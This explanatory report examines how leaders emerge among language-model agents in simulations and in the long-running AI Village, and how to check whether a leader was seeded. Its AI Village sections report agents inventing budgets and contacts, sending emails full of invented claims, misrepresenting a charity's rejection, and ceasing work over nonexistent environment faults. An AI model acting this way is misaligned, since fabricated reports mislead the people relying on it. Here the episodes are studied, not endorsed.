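# Emergent leaders and followers among AI agents in shared workspaces

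## What it means for an agent to lead when nobody appointed it

An emergent leader is a group member who comes to direct the others without being given that role. The idea comes from research on people. In a format called leaderless group discussion, psychologists give a few strangers a task and no chairperson, then watch who ends up leading. *A Study on the Relationship between the Dynamic Behaviors of the Leader*, which had strangers work on a creativity task in groups of three, starts from the observation that most such groups eventually form a leader. Software built on language models now works in groups too, and something similar occasionally seems to happen there, when one program starts handing out tasks and the others start doing them.

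People who deploy teams of AI agents care which agent leads, because the leader decides what the others work on, and a mistake in its plan affects them all. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the industry's aim as having agents delegate to one another and review one another's work. That would leave fewer people in a position to notice when one agent has taken over.

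### Agents and the places they share

A language model by itself only turns text into more text (many current ones also take in images). It does nothing between requests and keeps nothing from one to the next. To make an agent, somebody has to wrap the model in ordinary program code, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text that goes into the model), carries out whatever action the model picks, and puts the result into the next prompt. It can repeat this for hours without a person stepping in.

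Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies have shared a group chat since April 2025. Each prompt contains the organisers' description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, and the latest events, including recent chat messages. The model replies by choosing a tool from a menu, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing text or posting to the chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and prompts the model again.

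A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few hours of clicks and messages would fill it. So after every 40 actions, the harness in the Village prompts the agent to write notes on what to keep. Those notes go onto the end of its memory file, and the agent starts a new session with little else to go on. When the file grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it shorter, and information gets lost. Binksmith mentions agents that drop the fact that they have a Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again. A plan that one agent announces on Monday can be lost too. It will still guide a second agent on Tuesday only if the second agent wrote it down, somebody repeats it, or it is in a document that the second agent opens.

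A shared workspace is any environment in which several agents can see or change the same things, such as a chat, a forum, a code repository, a game world or a folder of files. Workspaces differ in how messages get from one agent to another, which directly affects who can lead. In the Village, recent chat is automatically added to every participant's prompt. In the forum built for the experiments in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents see a list of titles and have to open a post to read it, so an order reaches only the agents that open the post.

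In this report, a directive is a message that tells a named agent or the whole team what to do or not do. A run is one complete execution of an experiment with a fixed set of agents, from the first prompt to the last action.

### Where the evidence comes from

Some of the evidence comes from simulated towns and game worlds. van Duijn and colleagues describe Generative Agents, a virtual town with 25 inhabitants, each with its own persona and memory, and Project Sid, which placed up to 1,000 agents in the block-building game Minecraft. The agents in such worlds go about daily life, often with no particular task to finish, so researchers can watch for friendships, rumours, trades and rules. But the researchers also wrote the personas and starting prompts, and behaviour that looks spontaneous can come from a goal, role or trait written into an agent's prompt. This is called seeding, and van Duijn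 and colleagues point out that even the most open-ended simulation contains design choices that seed its outcome. These simulations also usually have no score, so it would be hard to tell whether a leader had helped or harmed the town.

Long-running open settings give agents real computers with internet access. The main example is the AI Village. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, compares it to a field site and says it is not a controlled experiment. The agents run on different models, their goals change every week or few weeks, and their work involves real websites and sometimes real people, which makes the Village the closest thing to an office full of agents. But it has happened only once, and nobody can rerun it from April 2025 to see whether a different agent would take charge.

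Task teams with a score are at the other extreme. Wang and colleagues gave each team of identical agents one of twelve problems and twelve hours to work on it. The problems ranged from fast code for graphics chips to formal mathematical proofs, and a program scored every attempt. Each agent had its own sandbox (a closed-off computer) and access to the forum. In the first prompt, the researchers told each agent how many peers it had and asked it to post clear successes and failures with the measured score, but left it free to post and read or not. The teams were flat, with "no roles, no manager and no assigned work". An experiment like this can be repeated as often as the budget allows, and Wang and colleagues could read 707 runs of a single model, with a record of which agent opened which post and when. With that many runs, one can begin to count leaders as well as describe individual cases.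 The runs can't show what the agents would do with a vaguer job or with teammates built on other models.

### Four ways to end up in charge

The simplest way for an agent to become a leader is by designation, when the experimenters or developers give it the leading role. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports that companies increasingly build agent teams this way, with a Manager agent on top that reviews the workers' output. But agents with the same title can have quite different powers. In one version of that paper's experiment, the Manager could reject a worker's output and require a revision, at most twice per run. In the other, it could only comment as it passed the work along. Wang and colleagues went further in a side experiment with orchestrated teams, in which one designated agent hands out all the work. They removed the forum, so the workers heard only from the orchestrator.

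In an election, agents choose their own leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) simulated votes among agents with different personas in a setting where the group does best by cooperating, and the candidates whose profile favoured rewarding the group won most often. An earlier experiment, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), asked teams to pick their own leader. Agents running on GPT-4 did so, but those running on the older GPT-3.5-turbo ignored the request every time, which the paper attributes to the model's training. In both experiments, somebody outside the team decided that there would be a leader and the agents chose only which one of them it would be, so an elected leader is no more emergent than a designated one.

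An agent can also appoint itself by announcing that it is the organiser. People do this too. *Who Will Lead and Who Will Follow?* (DeRue and Ashford, 2010), a theory of how leadership arises in organisations, quotes the basketball player LeBron James, who joined the Cleveland Cavaliers as a nineteen-year-old rookie and told the press, "I am the leader of this team." An agent can easily write such a sentence, but that doesn't mean anyone will act on it.

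The last route is gradual acceptance by the others, often without any announcement. In the study of online student groups *Should you become a leader in online collaborative learning?*, the researchers picked each group's leader at random. In one group a different student, N10, started adding discussion questions and encouraging the rest, and soon led more than the official leader did. Wang and colleagues describe something similar in one of their five-agent runs, in which the agents had to locate the hidden source of groundwater contamination. About an hour and a half in, agent_4 found a much better answer than any before. Eight minutes later, agent_2 posted a message thanking agent_4, specified the settings everyone should hold constant, and divided the remaining search among the team. Agent_2 never claimed a title, but by the third hour its teammates were citing its posts by number as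 their plan and taking the steps it had assigned.

These routes can overlap. An agent can appoint itself and win acceptance later, and a team can come to follow someone other than its designated leader, as N10's group did. Some cases also fall between designation and emergence. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that groups of agents invented specialised roles and formed shallow hierarchies without being told to, but they did so under one of eight coordination protocols, which ranged from a central coordinator to full autonomy. A protocol sets who speaks when and who sees what, so it can favour one agent over another without mentioning leadership.

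### What has to be true of an emergent leader

In DeRue and Ashford's theory, a person claims leadership by saying they lead or by acting as a leader, and others grant it by agreeing or by doing as the person suggests. Either the claim or the grant may come first. But if others never reinforce a claim, no leader-follower relationship forms.

Their full account also includes a change in self-image, as the person gradually comes to see themselves as a leader. This part is hard to apply to agents, because we can't tell from a log of messages and actions whether an agent has a self-image, and a model will describe itself as the coordinator if its prompt suggests that it is one. It seems safer to define emergent leadership by conduct alone. By that definition, an agent that nobody designated or elected is an emergent leader if it directs other agents, they act on its directions, and the pattern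 persists.

Directing means issuing directives, so a good deal of ordinary influence doesn't count. In one run on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best answer within ten minutes of its post, although the peer had not told anyone to do anything. Agents on these teams also announced which experiment they were about to try, so that nobody else would waste an attempt on it. Such a notice affects what the others do next, but it is a statement about the agent's own plans. If either counted as leadership, nearly every agent that posts something useful would be a leader.

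Only actions, not polite replies, count toward the second condition. Wang and colleagues found that thanking a teammate had become a habit in 71% of their teams, far more than could have had a leader in any meaningful sense. So replying "great plan" to a directive is weak evidence that anyone will carry out the plan.

Persistence is the vaguest of the conditions. DeRue and Ashford expect leadership to reinforce itself, since people make more claims to lead when others support those claims and fewer when others don't. They also describe groups whose members believe that several people can lead, where the role passes back and forth. If one agent directs a single decision and another directs the next, they share leadership and neither is the team's leader. How long an agent must lead to count as the leader depends on the length of the run. A few hours is a substantial part of a twelve-hour run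 but a small part of a project that lasts months.

In this invented case, a self-appointed coordinator without followers could be mistaken for a leader. Three agents are building a website. Agent A posts that it will coordinate, and asks B to write the tests and C to repair the login page. B praises the plan and thanks A, then goes back to the help pages it was already writing. C doesn't reply and spends the next hour on the payment form. At noon A posts a status table listing everyone's assignments, and B thanks it again. Someone who read only the chat would see that A issued every directive and that the team seemed happy with it. But the file history contains no tests, and the login page is still broken.

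### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a reported case can save effort by asking questions in the right order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Was the role planted? If the prompt made one agent the mayor, or gave it alone a goal that needed helpers, its leadership is no discovery.
2. How does the account measure leadership? A count of directives, a count of mentions and an observer's impression may well pick out different agents.
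3. How common is it? One leader in one run could be a fluke, and it matters how many other runs somebody looked at.
4. Do the others follow? This takes a record of what they did, and some reason to think they wouldn't have done it anyway.
5. Does it last, through new tasks, rewritten memory files and changes in the team?
6. Does it track competence? The agent giving the orders may be the ablest one, or it may be the one that posts most.
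7. Does it help? A team can follow its leader faithfully and still do worse than a team without one.
8. Can the account be trusted? Many published cases rest on a single memorable episode, which somebody picked out of a very long log because it was memorable.

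## Checking whether the leader was written into the setup: simulated towns and Minecraft

The easiest way to check a claim that a leader emerged is to read the prompts. The early simulations are good for practicing this because the researchers published much of what they told the agents. The models they used are years out of date, so the results are little guide to what today's agents can do. But the parts of a setup where a leader can be written in haven't changed much.

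### A party and an election in Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ran the 25 agents of their virtual town, Smallville, on GPT-3.5-turbo. They wrote a paragraph describing each agent, including its job and the people it knew, and the program stored each phrase as a memory. How much these seed memories affect an agent's behavior depends on how the agent uses its memories.

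Everything an agent perceives or does goes into its memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores every entry and passes only the top ones to the model. The score is the sum of recency, importance and relevance, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new memory (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the agent's current situation. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so an intention that keeps coming up in conversation tends to stay near the top.

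The program has the agent reflect when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happens two or three times per game day. It gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and prompts the model for conclusions, such as that a student is dedicated to his research. For planning, the model drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then breaks these down into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Conclusions and plans are also stored in the memory stream. A single planted intention can therefore lead to a plan, and then to a day of errands and conversations that nobody scripted.

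Park and colleagues planted two such intentions. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, began with a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m., and Sam Moore began as a candidate for mayor. At the start, no other agent knew about either. After two game days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both, and for each agent that said yes, they looked up the conversation in which it had heard. Eight agents, including Sam, knew about the candidacy, and thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party. Five of the twelve guests turned up. Of the other seven, three cited conflicts, such as a painter's upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

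The researchers wrote the organiser and the candidate into the setup, so neither counts as a discovery, but a fair amount of what followed was unscripted. Nobody planned how the news would spread, or told Maria, a regular at the café, to help with the decorations when Isabella asked. Five agents arrived at the right place at the right time because of conversations they had had up to a day earlier. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Maria also invited Klaus to the party, though the researchers had helped by writing a crush on him into her description.

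Some seeded details are easier to miss because they appear in another agent's description. John Lin, the pharmacist, started with the memories that his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind and nice man, and that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics. Park and colleagues illustrate how news of Sam's candidacy spread with a conversation between John and Tom about Sam's chances. A reader who checked only Sam's description would see the ambition the researchers gave him, but not that they also gave him a neighbour who thought well of him and liked to discuss politics.

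Users could also intervene during a simulation by speaking to an agent as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the message as a command. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. Anyone who read only the family's conversation would think the idea was John's own.

Park and colleagues state openly that the party grew from a single suggestion, and they make claims about the spread of news and about coordination, not about leadership, so none of this is a criticism of them. They measured how many agents had heard of Sam, but an agent can know about a candidate without backing him (in one conversation, Tom calls Sam out of touch). Testing whether Smallville produces organisers would need one run in which Isabella has no party in mind, and another in which the idea for the party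 is given to an agent that doesn't spend its days in a café full of customers. Those runs would have been hard to add in 2023, when simulating two game days cost thousands of dollars and took several days.

The agents were also very agreeable, which is another reason to want those runs. Park and colleagues think this may come from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though neither suited her character. If nearly every agent says yes, whichever one starts with a plan will find helpers, so the seed alone may determine who becomes the organiser.

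### Giving instructions in Minecraft

A setup can also encourage agents to direct each other without mentioning leadership. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), small groups of agents crafted items such as paper and bookshelves in Minecraft, and some of their behaviour looks like the beginnings of leadership. One agent, Alice, proposed to collect sugar cane while another, Bob, waited, and Bob pointed out that they would finish sooner if both collected it. In another task, Charlie was supposed to gather leather but started crafting things nobody needed. Alice and Bob criticised him, and he admitted his mistake and went back to the task.

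But their software runs every group through a fixed cycle in which the agents discuss what to do, carry it out and get feedback on the result. The discussion stage is designed for breaking the goal into sub-tasks and assigning them, so an agent that tells a teammate what to do next is using that stage as intended. Chen and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with single examples and give no counts. The examples don't show one consistent leader either, since Alice makes the first plan, Bob changes it, and the two of them correct Charlie together.

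In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker, Cortes and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera wanted to get away from fixed turns and workflows, so they put groups of agents into Minecraft that could talk and act in real time. Each agent had about ten modules running in parallel, for functions such as memory, goals and social awareness, with a central module that made the high-level decisions. The researchers could switch off a module and rerun the simulation to see what it had contributed (ablation).

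In one experiment, 30 agents with identical traits and the same goal, to survive and build an efficient village, spent 20 minutes in the same place. Every five to ten seconds, each agent's model generated a sub-goal based on a summary of what the others were doing. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each agent's role from five consecutive sub-goals. The village soon had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, which let agents track what the others were doing, the roles became more alike and no longer persisted.

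The prompts in the appendix of *Project Sid* explain part of this. Each agent began with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which together are close to a list of the available jobs. The prompt for choosing sub-goals told agents to keep their current one until they accomplished it, so some of the persistence came from the instructions. It also forbade them to become builders. Scouts and strategists appeared when the researchers changed the village's goal to a military society, and curators and collectors appeared in an artistic village.

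All 30 agents started from the same text, so the prompts can't explain why one became a farmer and another a guard. That difference had to come from chance, small differences in what each agent encountered, and the agents' reactions to one another. This division of work is a better case of emergence than anything in Smallville, but the experiment didn't measure whether any agent told the others what to do. One of the two traits they all shared was "You are independent and prefer to work solo", which is unlikely to have encouraged leading or following.

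### The planted influencers

In the tax experiment from *Project Sid*, some agents do try to steer the others, because the researchers gave them that job. The village had 25 ordinary residents, three influencers and an election manager, who stayed in a remote location. A constitution told residents to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest each tax season. There were five tax seasons in the first ten minutes. Five minutes in, residents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager turned these into amendments, the residents voted on them, and at ten minutes everyone received the new version. Five more tax seasons followed.

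The influencers opposed taxes in half of the runs and favoured them in the other half. The prompt for one opponent, Thorin, began "You are a warrior and community leader." According to the rest of the prompt, 20% was far too high, the rate should be around 5 to 10%, and Thorin should approach other agents and win them over. In a run with three anti-tax influencers, the residents changed the rate to between 5 and 10%, and what they actually paid fell from 20% to 9%. Payments rose when the influencers wanted higher taxes.

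So the village followed its community leader, down to the number that the researchers had typed into the leader's prompt. Thorin was therefore not an emergent leader. The experiment does show that a few agents with a fixed opinion can change a larger group's behavior through a vote, and the control runs help explain how. When Ahn and colleagues froze the constitution so that opinions couldn't change the text, payments stayed the same. Residents apparently paid what the law said, even after an influencer had complained to them.

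Even that influence may have come less from persuasion than it seems. The influencers could not vote, but they did submit opinions along with the residents, so the election manager would have received their proposals even if they had convinced nobody. Every run also had influencers of one kind or the other, so we don't know whether the residents would have cut their own taxes without them.

In a third set of runs, the researchers removed the modules for social awareness, goals and checking actions against reality. Payments then rose after the vote whichever side the influencers were on, which shows that the influence depended on those modules. It doesn't show that the leadership emerged from the architecture, because Thorin was still a community leader in the reduced version. Ablation tests which modules the agents need, but testing whether a leader was planted requires removing the line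 in the prompt that gives the agent that role.

Ahn and colleagues treated religion the same way. They placed 20 priests of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster in one town of a 500-agent world, told them to convert others, and counted an agent as a convert once it used words such as "Pastafarian". The number of converts was still rising after two hours. They describe this as a controlled introduction and contrast it with fashions such as pranking or environmentalism, which no group of agents was told to spread.

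They also note that the models learned from human writing, which no prompt edit can undo, so agents can't be said to invent democracy or money from scratch. The same applies to leadership, since any model's training text includes mayors, captains and project managers. When all agents run on the same model, they share this background, so it may explain why a group ends up with a leader, but it can't explain why a particular agent becomes that leader.

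### Authority in a village of two families

By 2026 some researchers were publishing lists of what they had built into their simulations. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village to test the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong's idea that rural society is made up of circles of obligation that weaken with distance from the self. One of their tables separates what they fixed in advance from what they count as emergent. They fixed family membership, skills, tastes, a bias in moral judgement, how close each agent initially rates the others, and a "kinship protection floor", which presumably limits how far family ties can weaken. They count unequal authority as emergent, and no agent's starting prompt makes it a leader.

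Twelve of the village's 18 agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. The simulation ran for 30 rounds. In each round, the program grouped agents into communities, mostly by how close they rated one another. Members made short speeches, and then each proposed how to divide its own labour among three goods and could add plans for up to three other agents. Every agent then decided for itself how to work, and the program pooled the community's output and shared it out according to the members' tastes. In one condition, all agents had the same skills. In the other, each group was better at producing a different good. Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times on the model DeepSeek-V3.

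An agent's authority score measures how closely other agents' later actions matched the plans it had proposed to them, from near 0 for little match to near 1 for a close one. Agents that proposed more tended to have more authority. When agents had equal skills, one that was one standard deviation above average in proposals to others was, other things being equal, 0.82 standard deviations above average in authority. When skills differed, the figure was 0.78. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated wealth and how close it rated the other members made no reliable difference. Adding proposals and speech to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 10% to about 70%.

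The link between making plans for others and becoming a leader is partly true by definition. Ji and colleagues set an agent's authority to 0 in any round in which it proposes nothing to anyone else, so agents that keep to themselves automatically come last on both measures. Plans that tell others to carry on as before also raise the score. Such plans would have been easy to write, because the division of labour settled early and then barely changed. Real influence could account for much less than the full 0.82, and the published coefficients don't allow us to work out how much.

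The ablation has a similar problem. Ji and colleagues removed the components that handled emotion, moral judgement and identity, and average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. But in the DeepSeek runs, the share of proposals addressed to others also dropped, from 44% to 14%. That drop alone would lower the average, even if agents were just as willing to follow the proposals they received. The paper also reports a 70% fall for a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but these numbers match DeepSeek's to the third decimal. Somebody probably copied a column by mistake, so it seems safer to count only two models.

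The setup may also contain an advantage that isn't in the table. In the equal-skills condition, the two families were the same size and had the same abilities, but the first family's average utility (a measure of how well the goods an agent received met its tastes) was 51.0, against 42.4 for the second family and 42.9 for agents without a family. With different skills, the first family again led, at 54.5 against 46.9 and 47.6. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a centre and a periphery forming. But if interaction alone had put one family ahead, each family should have led about equally often, and over enough runs their averages should have been close.

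Five runs may be too few for that. The researchers also set the agents' tastes by random draws and matched the draws across the two conditions, so a draw that happened to favor the first family could have affected both. Coming first in the program's list of agents could also have given that family an advantage in both conditions. Swapping the families' labels and tastes and running the simulation again would show whether either was responsible.

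### Unequal copying on a shared picture

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, took away the shared task. The agents played the Poietic Generator, a game Auber devised for human players in 1986. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square in a large common picture, saw the whole picture and drew what it liked. The sessions with language models had nine to 25 agents, lasted about an hour and went through four phases.

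At first the agents had no constraints, and 25 of them drew 25 elaborate, unrelated images. Auber then introduced a word limit. An agent that couldn't describe the emerging picture in few enough words had to copy a neighbour's pixels, and simple shapes began to spread across the squares. In the third phase, Auber replaced the word limit with a separate agent that told the others how unexpected the picture was, defined as the complexity of producing it minus the complexity of describing it. The agents then completed each other's shapes. For example, they turned an oval and a catlike shape next to it into a cat drinking milk.

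The leaders appeared in the last phase, when the agents also had to predict how the picture would develop. Another agent scored their predictions and put them in a ranking that all of them could see, and a following mechanism let agents pay special attention to the best predictors. A few agents took the lead, and others reproduced what they drew. When a new motif started elsewhere in the picture, the lead passed to other agents.

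Auber raises the objection that agents will follow whoever is at the top if they are shown a ranking and given a way to do so, and asks whether the ranking display produced the hierarchy or only revealed it. The agents already copied some peers more than others in the phase with the word limit, before there were any rankings or visible scores, and the difference lasted from one cycle to the next. Auber leaves open whether the display later amplified this, and proposes running the last phase with hidden scores.

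This is the right kind of argument because it looks for the effect in a condition without the suspected cause. But the prompt in the earlier phase told overloaded agents to copy a neighbour, which could also produce leaders, since some agents will be copied more than others just because of where they are. Suppose that nine agents occupy a three-by-three square and each copies one adjacent agent, diagonals included, picked at random. The middle agent has eight neighbours. Each of the four in the corners picks it one time in three, and each of the four on the sides one time in five, so on average 4 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/5 ≈ 2.1 agents copy it per cycle. For a corner agent, the average is 2 × 1/5 + 1/8 ≈ 0.5. The middle agent would keep attracting about four times as many copies as a corner agent solely because of its position.

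Auber gives no figures for the gap in imitation, so we can't compare it with what seating would produce. Auber also acknowledges that the experiments did not control for an agent's position, its place in the order of prompts or the wording of its prompt. Being copied is also not enough to make an agent a leader. The changes of lead in the final phase are more interesting, because a fixed advantage such as a good seat would tend to keep the same agent in the lead. But the sessions were too short for Auber to tell whether the lead moved around or kept returning to the same few agents.

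### How to run the check

Researchers can check whether a leader was written into the setup by listing everything in it that could favour one agent, removing or randomising each item, and rerunning the setup to see whether the same agent leads. Making the list is most of the work, because the apparent leader's prompt is only one of the places to look.

| Where to look | What could favour one agent | What to change in the rerun |
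|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt and starting memories | A title, an outgoing personality, or a goal that needs helpers | Delete the line, or give it to a different agent each time |
| The other agents' prompts | Friendship with that agent, or a good opinion of it | Shuffle who knows and likes whom |
| Information | Knowing the plan or the deadline before the others | Tell everyone at once |
| Position and order | A central location, the first turn, the top of a list of names | Assign places, turns and names at random |
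| Procedure | A stage for handing out tasks, or an instruction to imitate | Drop the stage or the instruction |
| Displays | Rankings, scores or follower counts | Hide them from the agents |
| Model and tools | A stronger model, or access that the others lack | Swap models and permissions between agents |
| Messages from people during the run | A private command to one agent | Rerun without them |

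Deleting Isabella's seeded intention to hold a party tests whether the town produces an organiser without it. If nobody organises a party, the seed created the organiser. If another agent organises one, the town tends to produce organisers and the seed only determined which agent it would be. Moving the intention to another agent, such as the pharmacist, tests how much depended on Isabella herself, including her job at the café. If the pharmacist then organises the party, the leadership came from the seeded text rather than from Isabella's own traits or position.

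Randomising everything at once is usually quicker than testing the seeds one at a time. If leaders still appear, and a different agent leads in different runs, the group is producing leaders without help from the setup. If no leaders appear, researchers can put the seeds back one by one until they do.

If the agents are supposed to be identical, seeing the same leader in every rerun is a warning sign. With five interchangeable agents and one leader per run, the chance that the same agent leads all four of four runs is 5 × (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 125. Such a result is a reason to look for a seed that the list missed, perhaps the order in which the program calls the agents. If the agents run on different models, a constant leader may instead reflect a real difference between the models. Swapping the leader's name and place with those of an agent on another model can separate the two explanations.

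All this requires control over the setup and enough money to run it many times, which is realistic for a task team but not for the AI Village. Only the list is available for the Village, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the logs.

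## Reading months of logs: leaders in the AI Village

In the first 14 months of the AI Village, one agent appointed itself coordinator, the whole group later elected a leader, and a handful of agents then trained a leader and worked for it. The organisers had asked for a leader in two of these three cases, which a short summary can leave out by describing each one as an AI taking charge of other AIs.

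### From four agents to 38

The Village began with four agents, which ran for two hours each weekday. Kozobarich counted 27 agents and an eight-hour day in 2026. AI Digest, which runs the Village, has a profile page for each agent on its site, and by December the page *GPT-5.6 Terra* listed 38 agents. Binksmith, who directs the project, says the organisers add an agent whenever a leading developer releases a new frontier model and rarely retire the old ones. An agent can therefore work with both a rival company's newest model and its own predecessor from the year before.

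Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account for email and documents, and a GitHub account for storing code. It can't open files on another agent's computer, so the agents exchange work through shared documents, code repositories and the chat. For part of 2026 the organisers split the chat into two rooms. One room, #best, had the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model. The other agents were in #rest.

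The organisers try not to intervene. Besides announcing each new goal, they usually send one to four messages a week. In the first few months, though, anyone watching could post in the chat, and some viewers gave the agents errands, so an agent that seemed to lead during that period may have been passing on a human's idea. The agents' standing instructions are nearly identical. As an example of an exception, Binksmith cites two reminders for Gemini agents, about how to click on things and about using one tool at a time, neither of which would encourage an agent to take charge.

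Outside researchers can download over a year of transcripts from the dataset site Hugging Face, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* announces grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyse them. Anyone can also replay old sessions or read a language model's summary of each goal, which may contain errors. Each agent's profile page shows how often it asked others to do something and how often the others did it.

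Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), points out that each model has only one instance in the Village, with a single memory, so we can't tell, even from the full record, whether an agent's habits come from the model or from what has happened to it there.

### The coordinator nobody appointed

In October 2025 the organisers gave the agents two weeks to reduce global poverty as much as they could. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself team coordinator during those two weeks. It sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded", and told another agent it would wait until that agent took responsibility for a document and fixed it. EduHeal Foundation's *Bot on earth?*, a reposted article, adds that Gemini told Claude Opus 4.1 to leave one document alone "to break the cycle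 of failure".

Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their article as far from rigorous. They quote Gemini's orders but don't follow up on what the recipients did. They also found a good deal of superiority in the reasoning the site displays for Gemini, but they suspect that a smaller model rewords it before anyone sees it. If so, the displayed reasoning is weak evidence of why Gemini took the role.

At least one of Gemini's orders during those two weeks got results. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the team had built a web page that helped people check which benefits they qualified for, and planned to advertise it on Reddit. On October 28 Reddit blocked every agent that tried to post. Gemini said the team was in a "Sunk Cost Trap" and ordered an immediate, total switch to emailing charities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to GiveDirectly, Evidence Action and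 two other organisations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for a second group, and by the end of the day the team had contacted more than 50 organisations. Gemini's screen had frozen, and it spent the same day trying to get back into its email.

The others did what Gemini told them to do, but with Reddit closed, email was the obvious thing to try next, and the team might have switched without an order. The principle Gemini cited was also already familiar to the group. AI Digest's timeline records that about a month earlier, the agents had coached each other out of "sunk cost traps" during a week the organisers had set aside for them to give one another therapy. An agent may get more cooperation by appealing to a rule the group already accepts than by claiming a title.

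The campaign achieved nothing for the poor. The agents received automatic replies, bounced messages and one polite rejection, from the charity Heifer International. According to Kozobarich, they then cited the rejection as evidence of interest. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Tekofsky found that during this goal and a later one, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. Gemini's order had sent the team in this direction, though Gemini doesn't appear to have told anyone to make things up.

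Gemini's authority didn't last. Over the next two days the others kept emailing, while Gemini struggled with its email settings. To help, Claude Haiku 4.5 created login credentials for it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it an eight-step guide. On the final day the agents worked on a different problem, two missing spaces in a configuration file belonging to o3, an OpenAI model. Gemini had appointed itself coordinator and its teammates followed at least one important order, but that falls short of leading the team.

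Gemini had a longer-lasting influence as the Village's self-appointed authority on software bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week in which it led the others in documenting 26 bugs. Binksmith eventually told the agents that most of their problems were their own mistakes, such as misclicks. By then some of the Claude agents had stopped attempting tasks because they believed the environment was broken. The debugging week may be a better case of leadership than the poverty campaign, since the others spent days on work that Gemini had started. Much of Gemini's other influence was a false belief spreading through the group, and an agent can spread a belief without directing anyone.

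### Other organisers in 2025

o3 had a similar kind of influence in the spring of 2025, when the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Its main task was to find a venue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 made up a budget, a phone and a contact list, and that the other agents tended to accept these as facts and write them into their memories. Tekofsky puts the cost of the contact list, which supposedly had 93 people on it, at more than eight hours of every agent's time. The organisers finally told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco, and 23 people came.

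AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone better with one of the Claude agents in charge. That may be right, but o3 was responsible for only one part of the event, and the other agents followed its false information more than its instructions. Viewers could also still post in the chat at the time.

The other early goals offer even less evidence of a leader. In the charity drive of April 2025, four agents raised $1,984. Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in most of it, but that doesn't make it a leader. According to the timeline, the team "established rotating leadership" during a holiday in June, when the agents could do as they liked. If the role did rotate, no single agent led the team. In September the agents had two weeks to run an experiment on human subjects, and AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes several of them starting on the planning at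 once. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that nobody had built the different conditions the experiment was supposed to compare.

### An election with a three-way tie

On January 5, 2026, Day 279 of the project, the organisers told the agents to elect a village leader, who would choose that week's goal. Several agents immediately drafted voting procedures and platforms. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that GPT-5 drew up a timetable and set up a ballot on Google Forms but never published it. The others waited past the 10:35 deadline until 11:25, then gave up and voted in the chat.

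The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can back as many candidates as it likes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received nine approvals each. The Village had 11 agents around this time. If all of them voted, each finalist missed two approvals, or six in total, so at least five voters must have approved all three. When agents are this willing to approve of one another, approval voting is a poor way to choose between them. In a runoff that forced a choice, DeepSeek received seven votes, one rival received one and the other received none.

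DeepSeek chose an interactive fiction game, in which the player reads a story and decides what happens next. The team had a prototype by the second day, but it had syntax errors, duplicate scenes and links that went nowhere. The first round of repairs restored a missing scene but created dead ends. The second fixed the dead ends but broke the endings. The third fixed the endings but left development files in the package, and the fourth worked.

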